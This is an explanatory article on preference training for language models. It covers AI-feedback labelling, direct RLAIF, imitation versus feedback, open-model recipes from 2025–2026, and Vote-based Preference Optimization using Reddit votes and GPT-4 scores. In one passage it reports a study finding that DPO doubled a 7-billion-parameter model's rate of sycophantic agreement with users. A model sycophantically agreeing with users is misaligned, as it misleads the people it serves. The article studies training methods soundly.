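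The researchers suspect that random sampling produces worse explanations. In one of their examples, about adopted kittens with a parasite, the explanation generated at temperature 1.0 included the false claim that one summary named the disease, when only the other did.

Averaging 16 samples instead of 4 made almost no difference, changing results by at most 0.4 points. If the samples were independent and each was right 70% of the time, an average of 4 would pick the right winner on 78% of pairs and an average of 16 on 95%. The observed difference was far smaller, so the samples evidently share most of their errors.

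Bai and colleagues had found a small gain from averaging five samples, and Lambert cites later studies in which repeated sampling gave a better estimate of a judge's verdict. The loss of accuracy may therefore be specific to PaLM 2 or to this task. It is also weak evidence about soft targets. Averaging may better capture how evenly the labeller's arguments are split between the two responses, even when it does not improve the choice of winner, and agreement with a single human label cannot measure that. The labeller may still be split on different comparisons from those that split people.

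### Direct RLAIF

A reward model learns from responses that the SFT model wrote. As reinforcement learning changes the language model, its responses look less like those examples, and the reward model's scores become less reliable. Lee and colleagues' variant, direct RLAIF, avoids this by dropping the reward model and having the AI labeller score each response during training.

The labeller rates a response from 1 to 10. The researchers averaged the possible scores, weighting each by the probability the labeller gave it, instead of taking the most likely score. If the labeller gives 6 a probability of 0.2, 7 a probability of 0.5 and 8 a probability of 0.3, the weighted score is 1.2 + 3.5 + 2.4 = 7.1. The researchers then rescaled the result to lie between −1 and 1, which turns 7.1 into about 0.36.

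With the small PaLM 2 XS as labeller, raters preferred the summariser trained with direct RLAIF to the SFT model 74% of the time, and to a summariser trained through a reward model on the same labeller's labels 60% of the time. Direct RLAIF has to run the labeller throughout training, whereas ordinary RLAIF runs it only once per pair. Direct RLAIF also uses no preference pairs, so there is no obvious way to include a vote share.

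### Feedback or imitation

None of these experiments test an important alternative, which is to have the strong model write good answers and train on those instead of using it to label pairs. Sharma, Keh and colleagues (2024), in *A Critical Evaluation of AI Feedback for Aligning Large Language Models*, argue that this simpler method accounts for most of the apparent gains from AI feedback in open models of the time. They call the model that writes answers for supervised fine-tuning the teacher, and the model that labels pairs the critic. In the popular recipes, the teacher was usually GPT-3.5 and the critic was GPT-4, so the feedback from GPT-4 may have been making up for a weak teacher.

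To test this, they trained several open models on about 46,000 prompts from ShareGPT, a collection of conversations with ChatGPT. They first fine-tuned the models on GPT-3.5's answers to a tenth of the prompts, then ran DPO on the rest with preference labels from GPT-4. This beat fine-tuning on GPT-3.5's answers alone, by more than 10 percentage points for most models. But fine-tuning on GPT-4's answers, without DPO, did as well or better in every case. When GPT-4 supplied both the answers and the labels, DPO added little or nothing. The pattern was the same with Anthropic's Claude in place of GPT-4.

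These results are striking because GPT-4 judged the final models with the same prompt it had used to label the training pairs, which should have given a model trained on its preferences an advantage.

Sharma and colleagues illustrate their explanation with a toy problem of 100 possible responses ranked by quality. The teacher's responses centre on the 80th percentile and the student's on the 40th. Feedback on pairs of the student's own responses improves the student, but few of those responses are as good as the teacher's, so there is little of that quality to reinforce. Imitating the teacher moves the student directly to the teacher's level. Feedback does better than imitation if the student can already produce some responses better than the teacher's typical one, because feedback can then reinforce them.

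Lee and colleagues' same-size experiment seems at first to refute the objection. They replaced PaLM 2 L with PaLM 2 XS, a labeller no larger than the model being trained. Raters still preferred the resulting model to the SFT model 68% of the time, which was not statistically significantly different from the 71% achieved with PaLM 2 L. This is surprising because PaLM 2 XS agreed with people on only 62.7% of pairs. Some of its errors were probably random enough to cancel out over tens of thousands of pairs, and averaging over both orders of the responses kept its position bias from favouring either one.

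However, the labeller could still have been better than the teacher despite the equal size. The SFT summariser had learned from summaries by Reddit users, which were weak. Raters preferred the RLAIF model's summaries to them 79% of the time. Even a small labeller may recognise a better summary than the average Reddit user writes. The summarisation result is therefore compatible with Sharma and colleagues' account.

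Helpful dialogue is a better counterexample. In direct RLAIF on this task, the labeller was the model that training started from, and raters preferred the trained model to it 66% of the time. Imitation could not have produced this gain, since a model learns nothing new by copying its own typical answers. So feedback can help without a stronger labeller, but this result does not show that feedback beats imitation when a stronger model is available. Testing that would have required fine-tuning PaLM 2 XS on answers written by PaLM 2 L, and Lee and colleagues report no such run.

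Sharma and colleagues similarly do not extend their claim to human feedback, because people find comparing answers easier than writing excellent ones. They expect AI feedback to do better when the pairs contain a wide enough range of responses, and they see a role for it in goals beyond following instructions, such as safety.

The later *Olmo 3* (2025) documents a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI, including a 7-billion-parameter model that had already been fine-tuned on a large set of reasoning examples. Further fine-tuning on answers from Qwen3 32B, a larger open model, lowered its average benchmark score from 70.3 to 64.5. Using the same answers as winners in DPO, with answers from the tiny Qwen3 0.6B as losers, raised the score to 72.9. The model could still learn from the contrast between good and bad answers, even though the good ones no longer helped as examples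 to imitate. Sharma and colleagues' advice therefore seems to apply more to a model with a weak start than to one that has already learned what it can from its teachers' examples.

### Preference labels in open models of 2025 and 2026

For those Olmo 3 reasoning pairs, the developers assumed that the larger model's answer was better, an approach called delta learning, so no labeller judged them. For the non-reasoning version of Olmo 3, they combined this rule with AI judgement. According to *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026), the data consists of 125,000 pairs labelled by the rule, 125,000 pairs that GPT-4.1 chose from the answers of 23 open models, and 10,000 multi-turn conversations. The paper also reports that, as a side effect, the 7-billion-parameter model's rate of sycophantic agreement with users more than doubled after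 DPO.

Olmo 3's developers replaced GPT-4o with GPT-4.1 as the judge and updated the models that wrote the answers, but the average score did not improve. It was 55.4, against 55.5 with the previous generation's preference data. They suspect that nearly all the new answers were good, so the preferred and rejected answers barely differed. Adding weak models to the pool raised the score to 56.3, and always using the worst answer as the rejected one raised it to 57.4. Combining these pairs with delta learning gave 60.4.

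The Japanese project LLM-jp also builds DPO pairs from answers with large differences in score. OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b scores several answers to each prompt, from 1 to 10 for helpfulness or from 1 to 5 for safety (*LLM-jp-4 Technical Report*, 2026).

These recipes deal with preference strength by avoiding weak preferences. If almost everyone would prefer the winner, a hard label is nearly correct, and the developer does not need to know whether the vote share is 0.95 or 0.99. But the model gets little evidence about pairs on which people are divided. Hard labels also do not limit the margin, and the Olmo 3 developers found that too much preference training hurts. Scores on some tests stopped rising after 75,000 to 100,000 pairs, so they tuned the size of the dataset.

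Some developers still use human labels. Lambert lists several of Nvidia's Nemotron models that were trained on both human preferences, bought from the data company Scale AI, and AI feedback. Few published recipes use specialised judge models, because general models have become good enough at judging.

Lambert also notes that AI judges now more commonly explain their reasoning and then name a winner, whereas Lee and colleagues and Bai and colleagues read token probabilities. This method improves accuracy but tends to erase the strength of a preference, as the clamped labels in Constitutional AI showed. Another recent form of AI feedback is the rubric, a checklist written for a single prompt. If the prompt asks for five obscure artefacts for a museum exhibition, one item checks that there are exactly five and another that each comes from a different culture. A judge model scores the response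 against the checklist, and the scores serve as a reward in reinforcement learning.

At least one prominent recipe still uses soft targets. *Ministral 3* (2026), on small open models from the French company Mistral AI, describes an online form of DPO. The model in training writes two new responses to each prompt, and a pairwise reward model estimates the probability that each is better. The developers replaced the hard winner and loser labels with a two-sided loss weighted by those probabilities, which is the general DPO loss with the reward model's estimate as p.

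## Vote-based Preference Optimization on Reddit votes

Vote-based Preference Optimization (VPO) also trains on soft targets, but it calculates them from human vote counts instead of a reward model's estimates. Cho and colleagues introduced it in 2024 and published a journal version in July 2026. The votes come from the Stanford Human Preferences dataset (SHP). According to Stanford's documentation, SHP contains 385,000 pairs of Reddit comments from 18 forums on subjects from cooking to legal advice.

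In one post, a user who had made a cheesecake with half the sugar asked why recipes call for so much. A reply explaining that sugar balances the cream cheese, eggs and butter got 101 votes. Replies from two people who also cut the sugar when they bake got 15 and 14, and one from a pastry chef in Brazil who finds the local recipes too sweet got 9. Hard labels rank the four replies and give each step down the ranking the same size, although the second and third replies are only one vote apart.

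### Turning two vote counts into a target

Let θ be the fraction of all potential voters who prefer the first response. Cho and colleagues treat θ as unknown and estimate it with Bayes' rule, which combines an initial guess, the prior, with the observed votes. Their prior is the Beta(c, c) distribution:

prior(θ) ∝ θ^(c−1) · (1 − θ)^(c−1)

The initial guess about θ is symmetric around one half because a dataset lists the two responses in arbitrary order. With c = 1, the guess treats every value of θ as equally likely. A larger c concentrates it around one half.

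If each voter independently picks one of the two responses, the probability of v₁ votes for the first and v₂ for the second is proportional to θ^v₁ · (1 − θ)^v₂. This is the binomial likelihood. Multiplying it by the prior adds the exponents:

posterior(θ) ∝ θ^(v₁+c−1) · (1 − θ)^(v₂+c−1)

The result is another Beta distribution, Beta(v₁ + c, v₂ + c). A Beta(a, b) distribution has the mean a/(a + b), so the target is

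p = (v₁ + c) / (v₁ + v₂ + 2c)

The posterior mean has the smallest expected squared error of any estimate of θ. Cho and colleagues could also have drawn a random θ from the posterior at each training step, but they use the mean to keep training stable.

The formula effectively adds c imaginary votes to each side and then takes the vote share. With c = 1, a split of 101 to 9 gives 102/112 = 0.91, 15 to 14 gives 16/31 = 0.52, and 14 to 9 gives 15/25 = 0.60. The imaginary votes hardly change the last result, since the raw share is 0.61, though Cho and colleagues present it as a case where the formula gives a cautious estimate because there are few votes. The imaginary votes matter when there are very few real ones. A split of 2 to 1 gives 3/5 = 0.60, while 200 to 100 gives 201/302 = 0.67, although the ratio is the same.

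VPO gives both of those pairs the same weight in the loss. *An Axiomatic Analysis of DPO and NLHF as Reference-Dependent Probabilistic Voting Rules* (2026) instead uses a version of DPO that weights each comparison by its number of voters. In that version, votes of 2 to 1 and 200 to 100 have the same target of two thirds, but the second pair has a hundred times the weight. VPO's equal weights stop a few popular threads from dominating the training. But they also give a target based on five votes, which may be far from the true share, as much influence on the model as a target based on 300.

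### The two losses

VDPO, the version of the method based on DPO, puts p into the general DPO loss. The margin m then stops at log(p/(1 − p)), which for this target simplifies to

m = log[(v₁ + c) / (v₂ + c)]

Since c is greater than zero, this is finite even when the vote is unanimous. Three votes to none give log 4, or 1.39, and ten to none give log 11, or 2.40. The raw share would be 1 in both cases, so it would set no limit.

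VIPO, the version based on IPO, starts from a sum of two squared errors:

(m − p)² + (−m − (1 − p))²

The first term is smallest at m = p and the second at m = −(1 − p), so their sum is smallest at the midpoint, m = p − ½. Cho and colleagues give this target before multiplying by β, as (2p − 1)/(2β). With a hard label, p is 1 and the target for m is IPO's usual ½.

*C2-DPO* (2025) shows that IPO is equivalent to a classification problem with a fixed soft label of σ(½), or about 0.62. This soft label keeps IPO's margin finite. According to the paper, soft labels can also keep the margin finite under the ordinary cross-entropy loss. VDPO does this with a different label for each pair.

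| Votes | Raw share | Target p (c = 1) | VDPO margin | VIPO margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 101 to 9 | 0.92 | 0.91 | 2.32 | 0.41 |
| 15 to 14 | 0.52 | 0.52 | 0.06 | 0.02 |
| 14 to 9 | 0.61 | 0.60 | 0.41 | 0.10 |
| 2 to 1 | 0.67 | 0.60 | 0.41 | 0.10 |
| 200 to 100 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.69 | 0.17 |

At the same β, VDPO's margin is about four times VIPO's near a tie, and the difference widens on pairs with lopsided votes because VIPO's margin never exceeds ½. Raising the target from 0.90 to 0.99 increases VDPO's margin from 2.20 to 4.60 but VIPO's only from 0.40 to 0.49. VDPO is therefore more sensitive to inaccurate vote counts on near-unanimous pairs.

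### Results on Pythia and LLaMA

Cho and colleagues tested both losses on two older open models, Pythia 2.8B and LLaMA 7B. They started from SFT models trained on SHP and two dialogue datasets, then made one pass through the preference pairs, using at most five pairs from each Reddit post, with β = 0.1 and c = 1. The baselines were DPO, IPO, conservative and robust DPO with assumed error rates of 0.1 and 0.3, and KTO, which is based on a theory of human utility from behavioural economics.

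GPT-4-Turbo did all of the evaluation, comparing each trained model's answers with those of the SFT model. The prompts were 360 Reddit posts, 20 from each forum, and 805 general instructions from the AlpacaFarm collection. Each cell below gives the win rate in per cent, followed by the length-controlled win rate.

| Method | Pythia, Reddit | Pythia, AlpacaFarm | LLaMA, Reddit | LLaMA, AlpacaFarm |
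|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 52.9 / 51.8 | 55.9 / 55.9 | 42.1 / 28.0 | 32.7 / 24.2 |
| VDPO | 53.4 / 52.1 | 57.1 / 56.7 | 51.8 / 41.4 | 55.4 / 49.6 |
| IPO | 50.9 / 49.6 | 56.4 / 56.0 | 48.8 / 42.5 | 51.9 / 48.5 |
| VIPO | 54.8 / 53.1 | 56.5 / 56.4 | 49.6 / 47.6 | 51.7 / 49.7 |
| Conservative DPO (0.3) | 50.6 / 50.7 | 49.6 / 49.8 | 48.4 / 38.0 | 52.1 / 45.2 |
| Robust DPO (0.3) | 50.2 / 49.3 | 49.9 / 49.8 | 39.6 / 25.4 | 26.6 / 18.1 |
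| KTO | 47.0 / 46.8 | 51.1 / 50.7 | 45.5 / 33.6 | 37.3 / 30.3 |

The standard deviations of the plain win rates are between 2.0 and 2.3 points on Reddit prompts and about 1.5 on AlpacaFarm. If the errors are independent, the standard deviation of the difference between two methods is about √2 times larger, or about 3 points on Reddit and 2 on AlpacaFarm. On Pythia, VDPO leads DPO by 0.5 points on Reddit prompts and 1.1 on AlpacaFarm, both well within the error. VIPO leads IPO by 3.9 points on Reddit prompts, which is suggestive at best, and by 0.1 on AlpacaFarm. On LLaMA, VIPO's plain win rate is 0.8 points above IPO's on Reddit prompts but 0.2 below it on AlpacaFarm, so Cho and colleagues' statement that their methods improve on DPO and IPO on every measure is not quite right.

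The reported standard deviations of the length-controlled rates, all under half a point, seem too small. These rates come from the same few hundred comparisons as the uncorrected ones, and correcting for length should not make them many times more certain. VIPO's length-controlled lead of 5.1 points over IPO, for LLaMA on Reddit prompts, is probably real but less certain than the reported deviations suggest.

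The clearest result is on LLaMA, where VDPO improved on DPO by 9.7 points on Reddit prompts and 22.8 on AlpacaFarm. DPO had made LLaMA much worse than the SFT model it started from. Asked to classify the sentiment of a tweet, the DPO model began a rambling list of definitions of "sentiment", while the VDPO model answered that the tweet was positive. Cho and colleagues also found that the reward margin kept growing during training under DPO but levelled off under VDPO.

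However, most of this gain does not depend on votes. Conservative DPO with an error rate of 0.3, which gives every pair a target of 0.7, recovers 19.5 of the 22.8 points on AlpacaFarm and 6.3 of the 9.7 on Reddit. The remaining gap of about 3 points in each case is about as large as the error. One could isolate the value of the votes by comparing VDPO with a run that shuffles its targets among the pairs but keeps each winner the same. The shuffled labels would be equally soft but would not indicate which preferences are strong. Cho and colleagues do not report such a run.

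No method made LLaMA better than its SFT model after correction for length, as the highest length-controlled win rate was 49.7%. So on LLaMA, VPO mostly prevented the harm that DPO does. Google researchers comparing RLAIF with RLHF similarly found no meaningful improvement on SHP after correcting for length.

Some evidence suggests that the models learned more from pairs with a large vote gap. Winning comments in SHP averaged 529 in length when the gap was large and 462 when it was small, and Pythia wrote longer answers after VDPO and VIPO than after DPO and IPO. Cho and colleagues take this as confirmation that the method works as intended. The result also means that if Reddit voters reward length for its own sake, VPO trains models to favour length more strongly than hard labels do.

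### How much c matters

Cho and colleagues also trained Pythia with VDPO at five values of c and tested each model on the AlpacaFarm prompts. The standard deviation of each win rate is about 1.5 points.

| c | Target for 101 to 9 | Target for 14 to 9 | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.92 | 0.61 | 49.1% |
| 1 | 0.91 | 0.60 | 57.1% |
| 10 | 0.85 | 0.56 | 53.1% |
| 30 | 0.77 | 0.53 | 48.3% |
| 100 | 0.65 | 0.51 | 50.5% |

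When c is large, most targets are close to one half, so training barely changes the model and it ties with the SFT model it started from.

The result for c = 0.3 is very odd. SHP contains only comments with a score of at least 2, so lowering c from 1 to 0.3 cannot change any target by more than about 0.033, yet the win rate falls by 8 points, to well below plain DPO's 55.9%. Chance variation between training runs, for example from the order of the data, is a more likely cause than such a small change in the labels. The reported standard deviations seem to reflect only the uncertainty from the limited number of test prompts, not this variation. If two nearly identical runs can differ by 8 points, the differences between methods on Pythia are weak evidence that any method is better, and that includes VDPO's 7.4-point lead over conservative DPO on AlpacaFarm. Several runs for each setting would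 settle this. The 22.8-point gain on LLaMA is too large to dismiss in the same way.

Cho and colleagues chose c = 1 because it scored highest in this test, at 57.1%, and they report the same figure in their main results. Choosing a setting on the same prompts used to measure final performance tends to make a method look better than it is.

### Vote targets in reward models

The targets can also be used to train a separate reward model. Cho and colleagues report in their 2026 journal version that VPO works in this setting and so fits into ordinary RLHF. A related 2025 conference paper, *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback*, found that graded labels produced better reward models than labels that only marked the winner, on both familiar and new kinds of data, and that including some tied pairs helped.

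Stanford's researchers took a simpler approach, training a reward model on the cooking forum using only pairs in which one comment had at least twice the score of the other. Although this left less data, the model predicted preferences more accurately on test pairs with a score ratio below 3.5, and they saw no real downside. VPO keeps the close pairs but gives them targets near one half, so these pairs have little effect on an untrained model under either approach. The approaches differ more later in training, when a VPO target near one half will reduce a margin that has grown too large.

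### Upvotes on separate comments

The binomial likelihood assumes that each voter chose between the two comments, but Reddit users vote on each comment separately and can upvote both, one or neither. Suppose two comments have 200 and 100 upvotes and no downvotes. If nobody upvoted both, two thirds of the voters favoured the first, as the formula assumes. If 50 people upvoted both, 150 upvoted only the first and 50 only the second, so three quarters of those who distinguished between the comments preferred the first. If everyone who upvoted the second also upvoted the first, all of those who distinguished between them preferred the first. VPO's target is 0.67 in all three cases because the scores are the same.

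Overlap makes the target weaker than the preference among people who voted. *Random Voting Effects in Social-Digital Spaces* (2015) estimates that about 0.25% of Reddit's daily visitors vote on what they view. The preferences of the rest could be stronger, weaker or reversed.

### Visibility and herding

A comment's votes depend on how many people saw it as well as on how much they liked it. If 5,000 people read one comment, 500 read another, and 2% of readers upvote each, the votes are 100 to 10. VPO's target is then 0.90 in favor of the first comment, even though readers like both equally.

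Earlier comments have more time to collect votes, so SHP includes a pair only if the higher-scoring comment came later. This makes the label more likely to be correct, which is enough for DPO, but it does not correct the ratio of the scores, which VPO uses. The winner's lead may understate the preference because the winner had less time to collect votes. It may also overstate the preference, because Reddit ranks comments by score and by default shows only the top 200, so a comment that moves ahead gains readers and its lead may grow for that reason alone.

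Stoddard (2015), in *Popularity and Quality in Social News Aggregators*, measured how large such effects can be for news links. He compared Hacker News articles that had entered the main ranking soon after submission with exactly three votes. Those that happened to start on the first page reached a median score of 35, and those that started on the second page reached a median of 5. But Stoddard also estimated how many votes articles would get if equal numbers of people saw them, and popularity on Reddit and Hacker News followed this estimate more closely than he expected. The most popular articles were probably the best ones. Scores can therefore put items in roughly the right order while exaggerating the differences in quality between them, which is a bigger problem for VPO than for hard labels.

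Reddit users can also see how others have voted. In *Social Influence Bias* (2013), Muchnik, Aral and Taylor added random votes to comments on a similar site. The experiment covered 101,281 comments, according to MIT News. A planted upvote made positive ratings 32% more likely and raised final ratings by 25%, while users tended to correct a planted downvote. On Reddit itself, however, Glenski and Weninger found in *Rating Effects on Social News Posts and Comments* (2016) that a random upvote had no significant effect on a comment's average final score, but a random downvote lowered it by 37.4%.

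The two experiments differ on which kind of vote has the lasting effect, but in both of them one early vote changed many later ones. Suppose that two comments would have scored 100 and 50, giving a VPO target of 0.66 and a VDPO margin of 0.68. If a single early downvote reduces the first score by 37.4%, to about 63, the target falls to 0.56 and the margin falls by two thirds, to 0.22.

Votes that influence one another also carry less evidence than their number suggests. If ten Reddit votes are worth one independent vote, one should divide both counts by ten before using the formula. With c = 1, this is the same as leaving the counts alone and setting c to 10:

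(v₁/10 + 1) / (v₁/10 + v₂/10 + 2) = (v₁ + 10) / (v₁ + v₂ + 20)

So there is a good argument for using a larger c on Reddit than on independent votes, though the test above is too noisy to determine how much larger. Raising c does not correct biases, such as one comment having had far more readers than the other.

### Scores net of downvotes

Cho and colleagues use Reddit scores directly as v₁ and v₂, but a score is one plus the upvotes minus the downvotes. A comment with 10 upvotes and no downvotes has a score of 11, and so does a comment with 100 upvotes and 90 downvotes. The formula treats the two alike, even though the second has 190 votes and is highly controversial, and the method is supposed to tell controversial responses from clear ones. The extra point in every score also acts like an imaginary vote for each response, so c = 1 has the effect of c = 2 on the actual net votes.

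Scores can be negative, which could produce a target below 0 or above 1. SHP's minimum score of 2 prevents this but removes the comments that voters disliked most.

*The Language of Approval* (2025) treats a Reddit score as a sign of a community's approval, which doesn't guarantee that the comment is accurate or good. *The Wisdom of the Loudest* (2026), an audit of Reddit's AI search, cites earlier findings that upvotes depend partly on how people write. Stanford warns that the preferred comment in SHP is not necessarily the more factual one, and that Reddit users are disproportionately male and from Western, English-speaking countries.

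Cho and colleagues give an example in which someone asks why shower water feels different on the head and the body. A comment that nerves are spread unevenly, with advice to look up "human homunculus", scored 21, and an explanation that hair absorbs some of the heat scored 9. They consider the first comment engaging but unclear. VPO lowers the target probability that the first comment is better from 1 to 0.69, which limits the harm but still trains the model to prefer the less clear comment.

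Asking several people to compare the same two responses avoids the problems with visibility, herding and net scores. In *FGD-Align*, Pan, Yu and colleagues use such data with the same loss as VDPO. They score a judgement that one response is clearly better as 0.9, slightly better as 0.7 and a tie as 0.5. Instead of using a plain vote share as the target, they combine the judgements, taking account of how closely each annotator agrees with the group. They report better accuracy than several DPO variants and better handling of ambiguous pairs, but their two human datasets contain only about 10,000 and 12,000 pairs.

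## GPT-4 scores in place of votes

Few preference datasets include vote counts, so Cho and colleagues also tried VPO on GPT-4's scores from UltraFeedback, a public dataset. They computed pseudo-votes from the scores and left the rest of the method unchanged.

### What UltraFeedback contains

In *UltraFeedback*, Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2023) set out to give open-source developers a large set of preference data without paying for human labels. They gathered 63,967 prompts from six public datasets, including TruthfulQA, a set of questions that people may get wrong because of common misconceptions, and ShareGPT, a collection of conversations with ChatGPT. For each prompt, they drew four models at random from a pool of 17, ranging from GPT-4 to small open models such as Alpaca-7B, and had each write a response. The resulting 255,864 responses varied widely in quality.

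GPT-4 assessed every response in two ways. In the first, it rated all four responses to a prompt together, from 1 to 5, on instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness. The labelling prompt described what each rating meant, and GPT-4 had to justify each rating it gave. In the second, it received a single response, wrote a critique and gave an overall score.

To check the data against human judgement, Cui and colleagues trained a 13-billion-parameter reward model on the aspect ratings alone. It picked the response people preferred in about 67% of pairs, averaged over four human datasets. On SHP's Reddit pairs, it agreed with the voters 68.4% of the time. GPT-4's ratings therefore contain a fair amount of information about which comment Reddit users will favour, although this test doesn't measure how well they predict the size of the lead.

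The overall scores may be less reliable than the aspect ratings. When Cui and colleagues mixed UltraFeedback with human data, reward models based on the two kinds of score were about equally accurate on three of the four test sets. On the fourth, WebGPT, the model based on overall scores was less accurate (62.0% against 65.2%). One of their explanations is that GPT-4 may have applied inconsistent standards, because it gave each overall score in a separate query with no other response to compare against. Any inconsistency matters for VPO because each of its targets depends on the difference between two of these scores.

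DPO needs pairs, and most developers use a "binarized" version of UltraFeedback that has one pair per prompt. According to *Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice* (2025), the response with the highest overall score becomes the winner, and a random one of the other three becomes the loser. If the two have the same score, DPO still trains on a hard label, while VPO sets the target to 0.5.

### From scores to pseudo-votes

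Cho and colleagues used the binarized version, where the overall scores run from 1 to 10. They could have put the scores straight into VPO's formula as vote counts, but the targets would have been very flat. With c = 1, scores of 9 and 8 give

p = (9 + 1) / (9 + 8 + 2) = 10/19 = 0.526

and even the largest possible gap, 10 against 1, gives only 11/13, or 0.85. Raw scores also make a one-point lead count for more between bad responses than between good ones, since 2 against 1 gives 0.60.

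They therefore raised 2 to the power of each score, so that v = 2^score, and kept c = 1. A score of 9 becomes 512 pseudo-votes and a score of 8 becomes 256:

p = (512 + 1) / (512 + 256 + 2) = 513/770 = 0.666

| GPT-4's scores | Pseudo-votes | Target from raw scores | Target from 2^score | VDPO margin from 2^score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 and 8 | 512 and 256 | 0.53 | 0.67 | 0.69 |
| 9 and 7 | 512 and 128 | 0.56 | 0.80 | 1.38 |
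| 9 and 5 | 512 and 32 | 0.63 | 0.94 | 2.74 |
| 10 and 1 | 1,024 and 2 | 0.85 | 0.997 | 5.83 |
| 2 and 1 | 4 and 2 | 0.60 | 0.63 | 0.51 |

Cho and colleagues briefly explain the exponent as a way to adjust for the different scales of scores and votes and to get whole numbers, but it has a much larger effect than their explanation suggests.

### A Bradley–Terry model with a chosen scale

Call the two scores a and b, and leave out the imaginary votes that c adds. The target is then

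p = 2^a / (2^a + 2^b) = 1 / (1 + 2^−(a − b))

Since 2 is e^(ln 2), this is the logistic function of a multiple of the score gap:

p = σ(ln 2 · (a − b)), where ln 2 ≈ 0.693

This is the Bradley–Terry model, with 0.693 times GPT-4's score as the reward. Each extra point doubles the odds in favour of a response, whatever the starting level. A VDPO model trained on these targets learns to reproduce GPT-4's score gaps as reward margins, at 0.693 per point.

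The imaginary votes barely change the target unless both scores are very low. They lower it from 0.667 to 0.666 for scores of 9 and 8, but to 0.625 for scores of 2 and 1.

In the original formula, c made VPO's estimates cautious when few people had voted. The number of pseudo-votes, however, does not measure the amount of evidence. Two responses with scores of 10 have 2,048 pseudo-votes between them and two with scores of 1 have four, although GPT-4 scored each response only once in both cases. Scores of 9 and 8 give 512 and 256 pseudo-votes whether they come from one scoring or are averages of ten, even though the averages are better evidence. If these were real votes, they would pin down the vote share to within about 0.017, which is far too precise for a single scoring of each response.

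Raising c would not restore the caution. With c = 100, the target falls to 0.63 for scores of 9 and 8, and to 0.51 for scores of 3 and 2. The larger prior mostly trains the model to ignore differences between poor responses, and there is no obvious reason to do that.

### Why base 2?

The base determines how confident the targets are. Cho and colleagues don't explain why they chose 2, and they report no runs with a different base. The table again leaves out the imaginary votes.

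| Base | Margin per point | Target for a 1-point lead | Target for a 4-point lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0.41 | 0.60 | 0.84 |
| 2 | 0.69 | 0.67 | 0.94 |
| 4 | 1.39 | 0.80 | 0.996 |
| 10 | 2.30 | 0.91 | 0.9999 |

With a base of 1, every target is one half and the model learns nothing, while a very large base turns every target into a hard label unless the scores are tied. The right base also depends on the scoring scale. If GPT-4 had made the same judgements on a scale from 1 to 5, scores of 9 and 5 would have been about 4.6 and 2.8, and base 2 would have given a target of 0.77 instead of 0.94.

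*Margin Matching Preference Optimization* (2024) uses the same form without mentioning votes. It sets the target to σ(γ × quality gap), where γ is a scaling parameter that the developer chooses. The 2^score rule is the special case where γ is 0.693.

VDPO stops when β times the gap in log-ratios equals ln(base) times the score gap, so the base and β affect the end point only through the ratio ln(base)/β. Base 2 with β = 0.1 therefore has the same end point as base 4 with β = 0.2. At either setting, a one-point lead multiplies the model's odds of giving the higher-scored response by 2¹⁰, or 1,024, and a four-point lead multiplies them by about a trillion.

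*Disentangling Optimization Scale from Preference Scale in DPO* (2026) makes a similar argument about ordinary DPO. It treats β as the ratio of an optimisation scale to a scale for the noise in people's preferences, and comparisons alone can determine only the ratio. Several human votes on the same pair help to separate the two scales, because they show how much people disagree. GPT-4's scores don't measure that disagreement, so choosing a base means assuming how large it is. A developer with some human votes could check the assumption. For instance, if people chose the higher-scored response in 60% of comparisons where the scores differed by one point, the base should be 1.5.

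A score gap and a vote share can also differ because people disagree about what makes a response good. *Helpful or Safe?* objects that the binarized labels reduce GPT-4's ratings on four qualities to one verdict, which forces a choice of values when helpfulness conflicts with safety. Suppose GPT-4 gives a frank answer 9 and a guarded one 5. The target is 0.94, even if 40% of people would put safety first and choose the guarded answer. No choice of base can fix this, because another pair with the same scores may involve no conflict, and the two pairs need different targets.

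Other methods use UltraFeedback's scores elsewhere in the loss. *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences* (2025) compares several of them. One requires the winner to lead by an extra margin δ taken from the scores. Subtracting δ from m gives the loss −log σ(m − δ). Another multiplies the ordinary DPO loss by δ, so that pairs with a larger score gap count for more. Both distinguish strong preferences from weak ones, but neither stops pushing the margin up. On a pair with a four-point gap, when the margin m is 4, the first still pushes it up with a force of 0.5 and the second with 0.07, while VDPO pushes it down with a force of 0.04.

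The same paper proposes inferring the margins from judgements about which of two preferences is stronger. The intuition is the same as for choosing between two responses instead of grading them, and the method does not depend on how GPT-4 uses a ten-point scale.

### Results on Pythia

Cho and colleagues ran this experiment only on Pythia 2.8B, the smaller of their two models. They fine-tuned it on UltraFeedback to get an SFT model, then trained and tested that model much as they had on Reddit, but with 500 UltraFeedback prompts instead of the Reddit posts. The table shows percentage win rates against the SFT model.

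| Method | UltraFeedback | UltraFeedback, length-controlled | AlpacaFarm | AlpacaFarm, length-controlled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 50.10 | 52.13 | 53.92 | 58.12 |
| VDPO | 57.40 | 56.82 | 56.90 | 56.55 |
| IPO | 53.74 | 53.62 | 50.94 | 50.58 |
| VIPO | 54.32 | 54.10 | 51.93 | 51.58 |

VDPO's lead of 7.3 points over DPO on UltraFeedback prompts is the best result here. The standard deviation of that difference is about 2.6 points if the errors are independent, so the limited number of prompts is unlikely to explain the lead. On AlpacaFarm the lead is 3.0 points with a standard deviation of 2.1, but DPO is ahead by 1.6 points after correction for length. VIPO beats IPO in all four columns, but never by more than a point.

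Adding the score gaps helped DPO, which has no finite margin, but changed almost nothing for IPO, which already has one. We would expect this if VPO helps mainly by stopping the margin from growing, and the differences between preference pairs contribute little. The evidence is weak, though, because VIPO compresses large gaps. Its margin is 0.17 for a one-point lead and only 0.44 for a four-point lead.

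Cho and colleagues did not test conservative DPO here, though it would have helped to separate the two explanations. In the Reddit experiments, conservative DPO had achieved most of VDPO's gain on LLaMA.

### Shorter answers

DPO made Pythia's answers very long, with an average length of 3,641. VDPO's answers were half as long. Cho and colleagues don't give a unit, but characters would fit the average of 305 tokens that Cui and colleagues report for UltraFeedback's responses. VIPO's answers were also shorter than IPO's.

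Cho and colleagues attribute the length of VPO's answers to the data. In UltraFeedback, winning responses averaged 776 in length when the score gap was large and 1,350 when it was small. The pattern on Reddit was the reverse. Because VPO learns more from pairs with a large gap, it should produce shorter answers on UltraFeedback and longer ones on Reddit, and it did. This is decent evidence that the size of the gap affects what the model learns.

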